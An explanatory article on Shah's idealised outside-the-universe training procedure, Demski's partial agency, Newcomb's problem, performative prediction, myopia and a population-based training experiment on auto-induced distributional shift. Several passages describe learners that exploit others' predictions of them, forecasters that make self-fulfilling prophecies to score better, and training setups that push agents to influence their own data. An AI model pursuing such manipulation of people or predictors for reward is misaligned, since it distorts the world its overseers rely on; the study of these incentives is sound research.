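# Full agency in a Cartesian setting: training an agent from outside the universe on whole universe-histories

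## What is the outside-the-universe algorithm?

The outside-the-universe algorithm is an idealized procedure for training an agent, which is anything that receives observations and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. The procedure simulates the entire history of a universe containing the agent, scores that history at its end, improves the agent, and repeats until the agent is optimal. Rohin Shah described it in 2019 in a comment on Abram Demski's essay *Partial Agency*, published the same year. Nobody could run it on the real universe, but decision theorists use it as a standard of comparison. It gives a fairly exact meaning to "full agency", the use of every channel by which an agent's way of acting affects the outcome, and so lets them describe what a more limited agent leaves out.

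### The procedure

Shah was at about that time a doctoral student at UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, as he told the audience of his talk *What's been happening in AI alignment*. In the comment on *Partial Agency* he wanted an agent that optimizes a goal over the whole course of a universe. The steps are these:

1. Simulate the universe from beginning to end, and let the agent take its actions along the way.
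2. Compute the reward at the end.
3. Use that reward to improve the agent, so that it does better.
4. Repeat until the agent is optimal.

Shah added that the procedure should use no discount factor, a number below one by which many training methods multiply a reward for each step of delay. Anyone who cares less about later times should write that preference into the goal. He also set aside all difficulties of optimization, so the search never gets stuck on a mediocre agent or runs out of time. Only the agent's performance in the "actual" universe counts, however badly it did in the discarded runs.

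He then made three claims about the finished agent:

- It is not myopic: it optimizes over the entire universe-history and not over some nearer result, such as the current answer or episode.
- If something in the universe comes to predict it well, it behaves as functional decision theory recommends, the theory on which an agent chooses as though it were settling the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs, a predictor's model included.
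- In a game with another agent in the universe it does not play a Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies in which nobody gains by changing their own while the others' stay fixed), but reasons correctly about the other agent's beliefs about it and exploits them as best it can.

Shah gave each claim a sentence and derived none of them.

### The question behind it

Demski, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, posted his essay in late September 2019 and labelled it "very rough intuitions". He had noticed that three ideas then under discussion seemed to describe the same phenomenon. Myopia means optimizing a near-term result without regard to effects on later ones. A stop-gradient improves a strategy through one channel while treating its effect through another as fixed. Demski called the third idea "directionality" and used belief as his example. When our beliefs and reality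 disagree, we change our beliefs, although changing reality would remove the disagreement just as well. In each case, something optimizes through some of the routes open to it and ignores others, which Demski called partial agency.

Demski was puzzled by how common partial agency is. An optimizer that ignores some of its channels misses possible gains, so a rival that used all of them should eventually displace it. His tentative answer was that learning is basically episodic. A learner has to do more or less the same thing repeatedly and get feedback each time, and the feedback from one episode does little to reward whatever the learner did to improve another. On this view, selection processes produce partial agents by default. Demski wrote that he did not yet know of a learning setup that encouraged full agency instead.

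Shah proposed an algorithm in a comment on the essay. He began by admitting that he had not understood the essay, and by the end he thought he had more or less answered it. In Demski's terms, his proposal makes the episode as long as the universe, so there is no later episode for the training to leave out.

Demski roughly agreed, replying that full agency is best thought of as "fully cartesian idealized UDT", which "learns" by searching for the best policy. UDT (updateless decision theory) tells an agent to do whatever its earlier self would have committed it to do. Demski used the same image in a post about three weeks after the essay, likening full agency to Cartesian dualism, in which the agent sits fully outside the universe and optimizes. He and Shah disagreed about why real learners fall short of the ideal, particularly about how much of the shortfall comes from assuming that training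 examples are independent of one another.

Demski did not think their agreement on the ideal settled the original question. Another commenter on *Partial Agency* had proposed using evolutionary algorithms to get non-myopic agents, at least in environments that one can simulate. Demski objected that this assumes too much, because anyone who can simulate an environment can optimize perfectly from outside it and so get full agency. The hard case, for Demski, is a learner that cannot be optimized from outside its environment. The same objection applies to Shah's procedure as a recipe for building agents, but not as a definition of the target.

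### Policies, histories and scores

To "improve the agent" is to improve its policy, the rule that fixes what the agent does after every possible sequence of observations. Suppose an agent lives for two days, sees either sun or rain each morning, and then either works or rests. Its policy has to cover six sequences of observations, two for the first morning and four for the second. With two actions available after each, there are 2⁶ = 64 policies. A single plan such as "work, then rest" specifies much less than a policy, since it doesn't cover what to do if the weather turns out differently.

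Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), describe how a policy produces a history. Their environment has a starting state, a rule that gives the next state from the current state and the agent's action, and a rule that gives what the agent perceives in each state. The policy chooses an action based on the percepts so far, the action changes the state, the new state produces a new percept, and so on. In a deterministic universe, the environment and the policy together determine the whole sequence of states, so Shah's procedure can score a policy by running it and scoring the resulting universe-history. If the universe contains chance events, the score has to be an average over the possible histories.

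The score comes from a utility function over histories. Much work on learning agents instead uses a reward at each step and adds up the rewards. For example, an agent might have six loaves of bread and three days in which to eat them. If each loaf eaten brings a reward of one, then eating one, two and three loaves earns six, and so does eating three, two and one. A utility function over histories takes the entire sequence as its input, so it can rank the rising sequence above the falling one, or depend only on whether a loaf is left on the last evening. It can also add up daily rewards, so it can express any preference that per-step rewards can. The procedure can simulate all 28 ways to divide six whole loaves over three days and keep one with the highest score.

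### Agents outside and inside their world

Shah pointed out that his agent is Cartesian. The name refers to Descartes, who thought the mind was a different substance from the physical world. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explain the idea through two characters.

Alexei is playing a video game. He observes it only through the screen and affects it only through the controller. For him the game is a function from sequences of button presses to sequences of images, and he looks for the presses that bring the most reward. He can hold the entire game in his mind, along with every other game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself, because he is not part of the game.

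Emmy is an embedded agent, meaning that she lives inside the environment she wants to optimize. She has no well-defined input and output channels. She is smaller than her environment, so she cannot hold an exact model of it. She is made of the same sort of parts as everything else, so she can reason about and modify herself. Her choice of action is itself a fact about the world, and since she will take only one action, it is hard to say what it even means for that action to be better than the ones she does not take.

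The standard formal version of Alexei is AIXI, a theoretical agent due to Marcus Hutter that weights all computable environments by their simplicity and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) classifies AIXI as a Cartesian dualist because its policy is fixed and nothing in the environment can overwrite it, though its actions still adapt to what it perceives. Similarly, Shah's agent can respond to events during a run in any way its policy provides for, but no event can change the policy.

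Shah's procedure also separates the universe from the process that improves the agent. This second separation is possible without the first, as an older proposal shows. In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) treat the agent as a piece of program inside the environment, which computes it and can alter or destroy it. The agent is thus fully embedded, yet they define the best agent much as Shah does, by computing the value of every candidate starting program and selecting the one with the highest value. (Unlike Shah, they weight utility at different times so that the total stays finite.) They avoid the puzzles about an agent that reasons about itself, since the winning program will handle self-reference to whatever extent raises its value. Demski and Garrabrant describe this arrangement as a super-intelligent designer who looks at reality from outside and picks an agent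 to put into it, a position that no embedded agent can occupy.

The drawback of this ease is that Shah's procedure starts with the universe already divided into an agent and a remainder with an agent-shaped hole. Somebody has also made this division by the time a theorist writes down a decision problem, sees one agent fail in it and tries another. Demski and Garrabrant observe that making the division "is most of the work".

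### Selection that produces a controller

Demski also distinguished two kinds of optimization in *Selection vs Control* (2019), published a few months before *Partial Agency*. He recommends it as important background to the series of posts that *Partial Agency* opens. Selection tries out candidates, compares how well they do, and outputs one. His example is simulated annealing, a search method that repeatedly constructs a possible solution and gets feedback on its quality. Control acts only once. A heat-seeking missile uses its sensors to adjust its course, but it flies a single path, so every adjustment matters and it cannot go back to find out whether another path would have been better.

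The outer loop of Shah's procedure has the features that Demski attributes to selection. It can try any policy, and it gets direct feedback on each one as a score for a complete history. Every run starts from the same beginning, so the quality of one candidate does not depend on which candidates came before, and only the final choice matters. The agent within a run, like the missile, goes through one history, its early actions change what it can do later, and it cannot try again.

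So the procedure is selection that produces a controller. *Selection vs Control* gives a common example in which engineers train a neural network to steer a robot by running it many times in a physics simulation, where failures do little harm, before using it on a real robot. A chess program instead uses selection inside a controller. It plays each game only once, but searches through possible moves to decide what to play. Shah's agent might also search and plan during its life, but the procedure does not require this, because a fixed table of responses would be enough if it led to the best history.

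Demski did not think the line between selection and control was perfectly sharp. He argued that selection turns into control as the resources needed to evaluate a candidate go to infinity, because one can no longer filter the options by trying them and has to put forward a single option and try to make it a good one. In Shah's case, a learner inside the universe would need a whole universe-history to fully evaluate one policy, and it gets only one history, so a task that is selection from outside the universe is control for the learner.

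### What the procedure takes for granted

Shah's three claims rest on four idealizations.

- **A perfect simulator.** The simulation has to reproduce the universe in every respect that affects the score, including how other agents respond to this one. A search inside a model finds what is best according to the model. If the model is wrong about some rival's reaction, the procedure will deliver an agent suited to a universe that does not exist.

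- **Unlimited repetition.** The two-day agent had 64 policies. Over ten days it has 2,046 sequences of observations to cover, and the number of policies, 2²⁰⁴⁶, runs to 616 digits. A practical search would improve the policy a little at a time, and could halt at one that no single change improves although two changes made together would. Shah's instruction to ignore the difficulties of optimization removes both problems by fiat.

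- **A learning process that nothing in the universe can touch.** No event in a run can alter the score, damage the simulator or carry a trace of one run into the next. Orseau and Ring saw where this becomes awkward. In their framework, genuine choice belongs only to whoever sets the agent's initial program, "yet the programmers are also part of the environment".

- **All other agents inside the universe.** They may observe the agent, form beliefs about it and react to what they expect it to do. They may not run an outside search of their own. If a rival had one, the best policy for each side would depend on what the other side's search came up with, and the two searches would themselves be players in a game. Shah made the restriction explicit, and he gave it, together with the agent and its training being outside, as the reason why everything in his picture is straightforward.

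## What exactly does the procedure maximise?

Shah's procedure assigns each policy θ a value J(θ), the average score of the universe-histories that the policy leads to. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher J. This definition is complete, but J combines all of a policy's effects on the outcome. Distinguishing full from partial agency requires separating what the agent gains by acting from what it gains by being predicted.

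### One policy in two places

Demski introduced a notation for this in *Partial Agency*. He wrote an agent's payoff as a function f(a, a*), in which the agent's strategy appears twice. In the first place it affects the outcome through the agent's own actions. In the second it works through the other players, who know the strategy and adjust to it. For Shah's procedure, let F(θ, φ) be the average score when the agent acts on policy θ while everyone who predicts it expects policy φ. If they all predict correctly, φ equals θ, and so

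J(θ) = F(θ, θ).

Suppose a chair-maker chooses how much care to put into his chairs, a number θ between 0 and 1. Care costs him θ². Customers can't inspect the joints, so they pay 2φ², where φ is the care they expect of him. His profit is F(θ, φ) = 2φ² − θ². If customers expect exactly the care he takes, then φ = θ and his profit is J(θ) = 2θ² − θ² = θ², which is highest at full care, θ = 1.

Now increase θ by a small amount. The change enters F in both places, and for small changes the two effects add up:

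J′(θ) = F₁(θ, θ) + F₂(θ, θ).

Here F₁, the direct slope, is the slope of F when only the agent's actions change, and F₂, the prediction slope, is the slope when only the predictions change. Their sum is the full slope. For the chair-maker, the direct slope is −2θ, the prediction slope is 4θ and the full slope is 2θ.

A stop-gradient keeps the direct slope and drops the prediction slope. The predictions still change during training, since the customers find out about each new level of care, but the steps are not chosen to change them. At θ = 0.5 the direct slope is −1, so the chair-maker takes a little less care. His customers notice and pay less. At the new price, taking even less care would still raise his profit, so he continues until θ = 0, where he earns nothing. The full slope at 0.5 is +1, and following it takes him to θ = 1 and a profit of 1.

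The stop-gradient method stops where the direct slope is zero, or at the edge of the range if the slope there points outwards. At that point, θ is (at least locally) the best response to the expectations it creates. Demski wrote this condition as a* = argmaxₐ f(a, a*) and took it as an abstract description of a Nash equilibrium. The condition doesn't include the prediction slope, so the stopping point can lie anywhere on the curve of J, and in the chair-maker's case it lies at the lowest point.

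### Newcomb's problem

The standard test case is Newcomb's problem. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take either the opaque box alone or both. Before the agent chooses, a predictor puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty.

The obvious argument for taking both boxes is that the predictor has finished its work, so whatever the opaque box contains, both boxes together hold $1,000 more than the opaque one alone. The equally obvious argument against it is that agents who take only the opaque box tend to get a million dollars.

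To get numbers, let θ be the probability that the agent takes only the opaque box. The predictor has a copy of the policy. It runs the copy once, with its own randomness, and fills the opaque box if that run takes only the opaque box. If φ is the probability that this happens, then

F(θ, φ) = 1,000,000φ + 1,000(1 − θ).

The million depends on the predictor's run, and the thousand depends on the agent's own choice. Since the copy is accurate, φ = θ. The direct slope is −1,000 and the prediction slope is +1,000,000, so the full slope is +999,000 and J(θ) = 1,000 + 999,000θ.

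An agent at θ = 0.5 has an expected payoff of $500,500. If a stop-gradient method lowers θ to 0.4 and evaluates the change against the old predictions, the expected payoff appears to rise to $500,600. It actually falls to $400,600, because the predictor runs the new policy too. Each further step brings the same small apparent gain, so the method keeps lowering θ until it reaches 0, where the payoff is $1,000, whereas a method that follows the full slope ends at θ = 1, with $1,000,000.

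### What "improve the agent" leaves open

Shah's third step is to use the reward to improve the agent. He did not specify a method for doing this, and in Newcomb's problem the outcome depends on the method.

One way is to score whole policies and keep the better ones. An exhaustive search scores every policy. Evolution strategies search locally by making slightly altered copies of a policy, running each copy, and moving towards the alterations that scored well. Each simulated universe contains a predictor that runs the policy being scored, so the score includes the predictor's reaction. In the example, θ = 0.6 averages $600,400 and θ = 0.4 averages $400,600. Dividing the difference by 0.2 gives the full slope, 999,000.

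Demski discussed this style of learning in a later post, *The Credit Assignment Problem*. Credit assignment means using feedback to improve a strategy. He recalled an old dispute about classifier systems, which are programs made of many small rules. The "Michigan" camp gave credit to individual rules, whereas the "Pittsburgh" camp evolved entire sets of rules and judged each set by its overall performance. He noted that offline learning can take the total reward for one fixed design and then try another, because it has a function to optimize. Shah's trainer can do the same, with J as the function.

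The other way is to credit actions. The standard policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, samples the agent's actions from its policy and then makes each action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed. Lucky and unlucky episodes average out over many runs. Neither Shah's comment nor Demski's posts work out what this does in Newcomb's problem, but one can derive it from the probability of a history.

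That probability is a product. It has one factor for each action of the agent and one for each chance event in the rest of the universe. The average score is the sum, over all histories, of probability times reward R. The derivative of a probability equals the probability times the derivative of its logarithm, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. So the full slope is the average of

R × (the log-derivatives of the agent's actions + the log-derivatives of everything else).

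REINFORCE uses only the action terms in the gradient of a history's log-probability. Normally the omitted terms are zero, because the environment's probabilities do not depend on the policy. For example, a player's policy does not change the chance of drawing an ace. In Newcomb's problem, however, the box is full with probability θ, the policy parameter, so the omitted term is not zero.

At θ = 0.5, the four possible histories are equally likely. For both the agent's action and the predictor's run, the log-derivative is +2 for taking one box and −2 for taking two.

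| Predictor's run takes | Agent takes | Payoff ($) | Payoff × term for the action | Payoff × term for the predictor's run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one box | one box | 1,000,000 | +2,000,000 | +2,000,000 |
| one box | both | 1,001,000 | −2,002,000 | +2,002,000 |
| both | one box | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| both | both | 1,000 | −2,000 | −2,000 |
| **Average** | | 500,500 | −1,000 | +1,000,000 |

The action column averages −1,000, which is the direct slope, and the same holds for every θ strictly between 0 and 1. REINFORCE therefore trains the agent to take both boxes, even though each run simulates the whole universe and counts the whole payoff.

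Demski observed in *The Credit Assignment Problem* that policy-gradient methods assume "linear causality", so that future actions are never responsible for past rewards. In Newcomb's problem the payment does come after the action. The trouble is that how the box was filled earlier depended on the policy but not on the action the agent later happened to take.

If the predictor instead foresees the action the agent will take, there is only one random draw. The agent gets $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both, and REINFORCE computes a slope of +999,000 from these two payoffs. J is the same function as before, but the division into channels has changed, because the predictor's effect now runs through the action itself and belongs to the direct channel. J depends only on the policy and the universe, while F also depends on what one counts as the agent's action.

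If the predictor foresees the actual action with probability q and otherwise runs its independent copy, REINFORCE follows a slope of 1,000,000q − 1,000, which is positive when q exceeds one in a thousand.

Shah's fourth step is to repeat until the agent is optimal, which determines the kind of improvement he needs. If REINFORCE converges to an agent that gets $1,000, that agent is not optimal by the score of its universe-history, so the procedure is not finished. The trainer can compare whole policies. He could also repair REINFORCE by counting every run of the policy inside the universe, including the predictor's, as an action of the agent. This restores the missing column of the table, but it works only if the predictor actually runs the policy. If the predictor instead reads θ and reasons about it, there is no sampled action to credit, and the trainer would have to work out how the prediction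 varies with θ.

### Performative prediction

Machine-learning researchers study the same structure under the name performative prediction. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) starts from models whose predictions change what they predict. For instance, a bank that expects an applicant to default charges him a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Let D(θ) be the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters θ. The model's performative risk is its average loss on D(θ). This risk corresponds to −J, because a loss is minimized.

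"Performative Prediction" also defines a "decoupled" risk, the average loss of one model on the data that another model brings about, which corresponds to −F. It uses this risk to define two kinds of solution. A performatively optimal model has the lowest loss when each model is measured on the data it brings about itself. A performatively stable model has the lowest loss when all models are measured on the data that the stable model brings about, so retraining on those data returns the same model. Optimal models maximise J, and stable models are resting points of stop-gradient training.

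Their example is a biased coin whose odds depend on the forecast. A feature X is +1 or −1, and the model forecasts heads with probability ½ + θX. The true probability is ½ + μX + εθX, where ε measures how strongly the forecast shifts the odds. With squared error as the loss, the stable model is θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one is θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). Take μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.25. When X is +1, the stable model forecasts heads with a probability of about 77%, which matches the true probability. The optimal model forecasts 90%, and heads come up 80% of the time. Its forecasts are off by ten points, but they make the coin easier to predict, so its average loss is 0.170, compared with 0.179 for the stable model.

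A forecaster with full agency gives up some accuracy to make the world more predictable. Demski thought partial agency was exactly what we want in this case.

How far apart can the two solutions be? Perdomo and colleagues prove that the distance between any stable and any optimal model is at most

2Lε/γ.

If the model moves by some distance, the data distribution moves by at most ε times as much. The distance between two distributions is how far one has to carry probability to turn one into the other. L is the most the loss can change per unit of change in the data, and γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards as the model changes. The theorem requires γ to be greater than zero, which means the loss is strongly convex.

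The chair-maker example illustrates the bound. If the price is the data and θ² minus the price is the loss, then L = 1 and γ = 2. If customers paid only 0.1φ, ε and the bound would both be 0.1. The stable level of care would be 0 and the optimal level 0.05, so the gap would be half the bound. At the original price of 2φ², ε and the bound are both 4. The theorem still holds, but it rules nothing out because levels of care only run from 0 to 1. The theorem doesn't apply to Newcomb's problem, because the payoff is linear in θ and γ is therefore zero. The stable and optimal policies there are at opposite ends of the range.

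A stable point may also not exist. Perdomo and colleagues describe an outcome that is 0 whenever the model forecasts at least ½ and 1 whenever it forecasts less. Retraining alternates between forecasts of 0 and 1 forever, whereas the optimal forecast is ½.

Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, split the slope of the performative risk into the same two parts as above. The usual method, repeated gradient descent, collects data under the current model, takes one step as if the data were fixed, and repeats, so it uses only the direct part. In their example, the loss is θ times a data point, and the average data point is a linear function of θ. If that average is θ + 0.5, with θ between −1 and 1, the performative risk is θ² + 0.5θ, which is lowest at θ = −0.25. Repeated gradient descent settles at −0.5, where the risk is no lower than at θ = 0. Full retraining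 at each round does even worse, swinging between +1 and −1.

Their own algorithm, performative gradient descent, estimates the missing part. It assumes the data come from a known family of distributions, such as normal distributions with an unknown average. It first takes a few ordinary steps and records how the average moves as the model changes, then uses these records to estimate how the next change to the model will shift the data. Izzo and colleagues prove that, under some further assumptions, the algorithm converges to the optimal point.

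The formula J(θ) = F(θ, θ) holds only if the others predict the current policy correctly from the start. In a second paper, *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model* (2021), Izzo, Ying and Zou drop the corresponding assumption, since a population may need time to adapt. Shah's procedure already covers this case. If a predictor inside the universe learns slowly, its early mistakes are part of the history and count towards the score.

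Work on policies has developed in the same way as work on forecasts. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines stable and optimal policies for environments that react to the agent's policy, and gives an example in which a policy that mixes its actions earns more than the stable policy, which always takes the same action. Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, report that earlier algorithms all aimed at stable policies, by retraining against the current environment. Their own algorithm compares whole policies, estimating the full slope from the values of slightly altered policies, each in the environment it would produce. They prove that it reaches the policy that maximises the payoff plus a bonus for acting randomly, in a reasonable number of steps, if the bonus is large enough compared with the environment's reaction.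 Basu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Policy Gradient*, instead prove a version of the policy-gradient theorem, the result behind methods like REINFORCE, for environments that react.

### What "ignore difficulties with optimization" hides

Even following the full slope does not guarantee an optimal policy. Suppose Newcomb's predictor reads θ directly and fills the opaque box if θ is at least 0.9. The agent's average payoff J is then $1,000(1 − θ) when θ is below 0.9, and $1,000,000 more than that formula gives when θ is 0.9 or above. The slope of J is −1,000 everywhere except at the jump, so a gradient method that starts at 0.5 goes to θ = 0, even though its gradient has no missing term. Evolution strategies with small alterations fail in the same way, because none of the altered copies gets close to 0.9. A search through eleven policies spaced 0.1 apart finds the best one, θ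 = 0.9, which takes both boxes one time in ten and earns $1,000,100 on average.

If this predictor required more than 0.9, no policy would be best, since 0.901 beats 0.91, 0.9001 beats 0.901, and so on. The instruction to repeat until the agent is optimal assumes that an optimum exists.

Local optima are a common problem when others react to the policy. Perdomo and colleagues show that the performative risk can be concave even when the loss is strongly convex and the data react only mildly. The lowest points then lie at the edges of the range, and the starting point determines which edge a gradient method reaches. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) identifies conditions on the loss and the reaction that make the performative risk convex, which rules out local minima that are not global.

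Exploration is another difficulty. An agent that always takes both boxes never finds out what happens to agents that take one. Learning programs commonly avoid probabilities of exactly 0 by adjusting the log-odds of an action instead of its probability, but this multiplies the slope by θ(1 − θ). The full slope in Newcomb's problem is then about 250,000 at θ = 0.5 and only about 1,000 at θ = 0.001. An agent that begins with a strong habit of taking both boxes therefore learns very slowly, even from a method that would eventually get it right. The chair-maker is worse off if he starts at θ = 0, because his full slope there is zero and following it leaves θ unchanged.

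The slope estimate is also noisy. In the table, the contributions from single histories are as large as two million, while their average is −1,000. Without noise reduction, REINFORCE would need about two million simulated histories for the random error to shrink to the size of the slope.

A perfect simulator removes only some of these difficulties. In their survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) suggest that repeated retraining works well when the reaction is easy to simulate. This can only be right where stable and optimal points are close together. For example, retraining inside a perfect simulation of Newcomb's problem still leaves the agent with only $1,000.

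Kehrenberg and colleagues also explain why optimal points are much harder to find than stable ones. Universes with correct predictors lie on the diagonal of a map whose axes are the acting policy and the predicted policy, and the optimum is the best point on that diagonal. A policy is stable if no other policy would do better in the world it creates, so checking stability requires only that world. Checking that a policy is optimal requires comparing it with every other policy, each in the world that policy would create.

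## Why does scoring whole histories make the agent far-sighted?

A gardener looks after an orchard for two seasons. If he prunes the trees in the first season, he gets one fewer basket of fruit that season and five more the next. Each season is an episode, a stretch of experience that a learner treats as a unit when it uses feedback.

Shah's procedure scores the two seasons together, so pruning raises the score by 5 − 1 = 4. A learner that assigns credit per episode scores the first season's actions by the first season's harvest alone, so pruning lowers that score by 1. The five extra baskets count toward the second season's score, where they reward whatever the gardener did that season.

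REINFORCE gives the same two numbers. Suppose the gardener prunes with probability ½ and measures his harvest relative to an unpruned orchard's. The log-derivative is +2 when he prunes and −2 when he doesn't. Multiplying it by the total harvest for both seasons gives an average of ½ × 2 × 4 = +4, and multiplying it by the first season's harvest alone gives ½ × 2 × (−1) = −1.

REINFORCE failed in Newcomb's problem even with whole-history scores, because the predictor's run depended on the policy and not on the agent's act. Pruning affects the later harvest through the act itself, so the term that REINFORCE missed in Newcomb's problem is zero here. Non-myopia is therefore the easiest of Shah's three claims to establish. It holds whether the trainer compares whole policies or credits actions, as long as each action gets credit for everything that follows it.

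If the orchard lasts for many years, the example takes the form F(θ, φ) from before. Let θ be the probability of pruning this season and φ the probability of pruning last season. The average harvest is 5φ − θ, with a direct slope of −1 and a full slope of +4. Season-by-season training follows only the direct slope, so it acts as a stop-gradient through time. It produces a gardener who never prunes and gets 0 extra baskets a year, instead of the 4 he would get by always pruning.

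### Discounting

A discount factor limits foresight more gradually. Suppose training multiplies each reward by 0.9 for every step of delay. An act that gives a reward of −1 now and 5 after n steps has a total discounted reward of 5 × 0.9ⁿ − 1. That is about +0.03 for n = 15 and −0.07 for n = 16, so the act is worthwhile only if the gain arrives within 15 steps. With a factor of 0.99, the limit is 160 steps. In *Partial Agency*, Demski calls discounting a "soft" episode boundary, because rewards far enough in the future matter so little that they might as well belong to a different episode.

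Putting time preference into the utility function, as Shah required, can lead to the same behaviour if the agent collects a reward at every step. A utility function that multiplies the reward at step t by 0.9ᵗ also makes the agent turn down a gain of 5 that comes 16 steps after a loss of 1.

The two approaches give different results when the goal concerns only how things end. Suppose a shipbuilder cares only about the quality of the finished ship, which is 8 if he launches at step 10 and 10 if he launches at step 20. His utility function is higher for the later launch. Training with a discount factor of 0.9 scores the early launch at 8 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 2.8 and the late one at 10 × 0.9²⁰ ≈ 1.2, so it produces a builder who launches early even though his goal gives him no reason to hurry.

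So an agent can be impatient without being myopic in Shah's sense. If its utility function gives little weight to next year, the procedure will still find the policy that scores best by that function over the whole history. Demski conceded that it might be odd to call a myopic agent a partial agent if it merely has a time preference.

### Two definitions of myopia

Demski tried to define myopia in the post that likened full agency to Cartesian dualism. He considered an agent that makes a series of decisions and receives a series of rewards. A generalized objective assigns a weight fₙ(i) to reward i for each decision n. The objective is myopic if the weight on a given reward depends on n.

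The gardener who learns season by season is myopic because his weights are (1, 0) for his first decision and (0, 1) for his second. Shah's procedure uses (1, 1) for both. Constant discounting gives weights of 0.9ⁱ⁻ⁿ, which depend on n. But multiplying all of a decision's weights by the same positive number doesn't change the choice, and multiplying these by 0.9ⁿ gives 0.9ⁱ, which doesn't depend on n. A constant discounter therefore counts as non-myopic.

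Under other forms of discounting, the agent's earlier and later decisions can conflict in a way that no rescaling removes. Suppose the weight of a reward is 1/(1 + delay), and the agent can have a reward of 5 at step 10 or 8 at step 12. At step 0 it values these at about 0.45 and 0.62, so it plans to wait for the 8. At step 10 it values them at 5 and about 2.7, so it takes the 5.

Demski needed to model the decisions as players in a Nash equilibrium, each taking the others as given. If the decisions could be coordinated through bargaining, they would all end up serving a single shared objective, and myopia could not be defined.

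The definition doesn't rule out self-fulfilling prophecies, because the weights determine which rewards count but not how an agent may earn them. A forecaster with what Demski calls absolute myopia gives weight only to the current forecast's score, so it has no reason to spoil today's forecast to make tomorrow's easier. But suppose that forecasting a bank's failure causes a run that is certain to bring the bank down, while a forecast of survival comes true 80% of the time. Forecasting failure then gives the better score on that same forecast.

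A commenter on the post wanted a stricter kind of myopia, in which the objective scores the agent's output without reference to its consequences. Demski liked the idea but objected that scoring each output by its expected consequences turns any goal about the world into a goal about outputs.

His second definition treats myopia as a refusal to take certain Pareto improvements, which are changes that make somebody better off and nobody worse off. Here the parties are the agent's own decisions. Suppose that in each decision the agent gives full weight to the present reward and half weight to every later one. At each of three steps, it may give up 2 units of reward to receive 3 at the next step. Each trade is worth −2 + 1.5 = −0.5 when the agent decides on it, so the agent refuses all three. If it made all three, the net rewards would be −2, 1, 1 and 3. Weighted from each decision's own step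 onwards, these rewards would be worth 0.5, 3 and 2.5 to the three decisions, compared with 0 if the agent refuses every trade.

An agent that took every such improvement would behave as if all its decisions shared one set of weights, though Demski conjectured that no learning system takes them all. This definition does cover self-fulfilling prophecies, since a forecaster that fails to exploit one has missed a gain. Demski still found it unsatisfying because it describes myopic agents only by what they fail to do, so a designer can't learn from it what such an agent is trying to achieve.

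It also doesn't rule out the gardener's refusal to prune. Pruning would lose him a basket in the first season and bring no gain by the standard used for that season's decision, so it isn't a Pareto improvement. He behaves exactly like a far-sighted gardener who discounts by a factor below one fifth per season, so an agent's behavior doesn't always show whether it is myopic or impatient.

### When no policy is best

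Without a discount factor, there may be no optimal policy to find. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 − 1/n for stopping at step n, and 0 if it never stops. Stopping at step 10 gives 0.9, and stopping at step 100 gives 0.99. Whatever step the agent chooses, a later one is better, so Shah's procedure, which repeats until the agent is optimal, never ends. The policies it tries also stop later and later, approaching the policy of never stopping, which gets a reward of 0.

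A discount factor of 0.9 makes step 4 the best time to stop. With 0.99, steps 10 and 11 tie for best, and the best step gets later without limit as the factor approaches 1. Demski noted in *Partial Agency* that the limit of no discounting "is not always well-defined".

A bounded utility function does not solve this problem on its own, since the payoffs in the example already lie between 0 and 1. It does ensure that the policies' scores have a finite least upper bound, so the trainer could settle for a policy within, say, 0.01 of that value. If stopping at step n gave a payoff of n instead, there would be no such bound. Endless rewards cause a similar difficulty, because an agent that receives 1 per step and an agent that receives 2 per step both have infinite totals. Average reward per step is higher for the second agent, but it is unaffected by any loss confined to a finite period, however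 large.

A finite history fixes the procedure if the agent has finitely many actions and possible observations, because there are then finitely many policies and at least one has the highest score. With 1,000 steps available, the agent stops at the last one and gets 0.999. Shah's description seems to assume a finite history, since it computes the reward at the end.

For an endless history with finitely many options at each step, an optimum is guaranteed to exist if histories that agree for long enough have nearly the same utility. Discounted sums of bounded rewards meet this condition, but the stopping problem doesn't. Stopping at step one million and never stopping produce identical histories for 999,999 steps, yet one has a utility of almost 1 and the other has a utility of 0. Because the condition limits how much the distant future can matter, it brings back some impatience, although the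 impatience is now in the utility function, where Shah wanted it.

### An outer loop that spans episodes

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), Krueger, Maharaj and Leike tested a small version of the mechanism. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a learner causes in its own data, as when a news recommender changes its readers' interests. They asked whether changing the training method while keeping the same rewards would lead a learner that normally ignores this influence to exploit it.

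Their main test is a prisoner's dilemma in which the agent plays against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperate | ½ | 0 |

Defecting gains the agent ½ immediately but loses it 1 at the next step. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −½. As in the orchard example, but with smaller numbers, the direct slope for cooperation is negative (−½) and the full slope is positive (+½).

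The basic learner, REINFORCE with a discount factor of zero, almost never learned to cooperate. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop of population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel and, every T steps, replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth. They tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000. The agents often learned to cooperate when the population was large and T was small.

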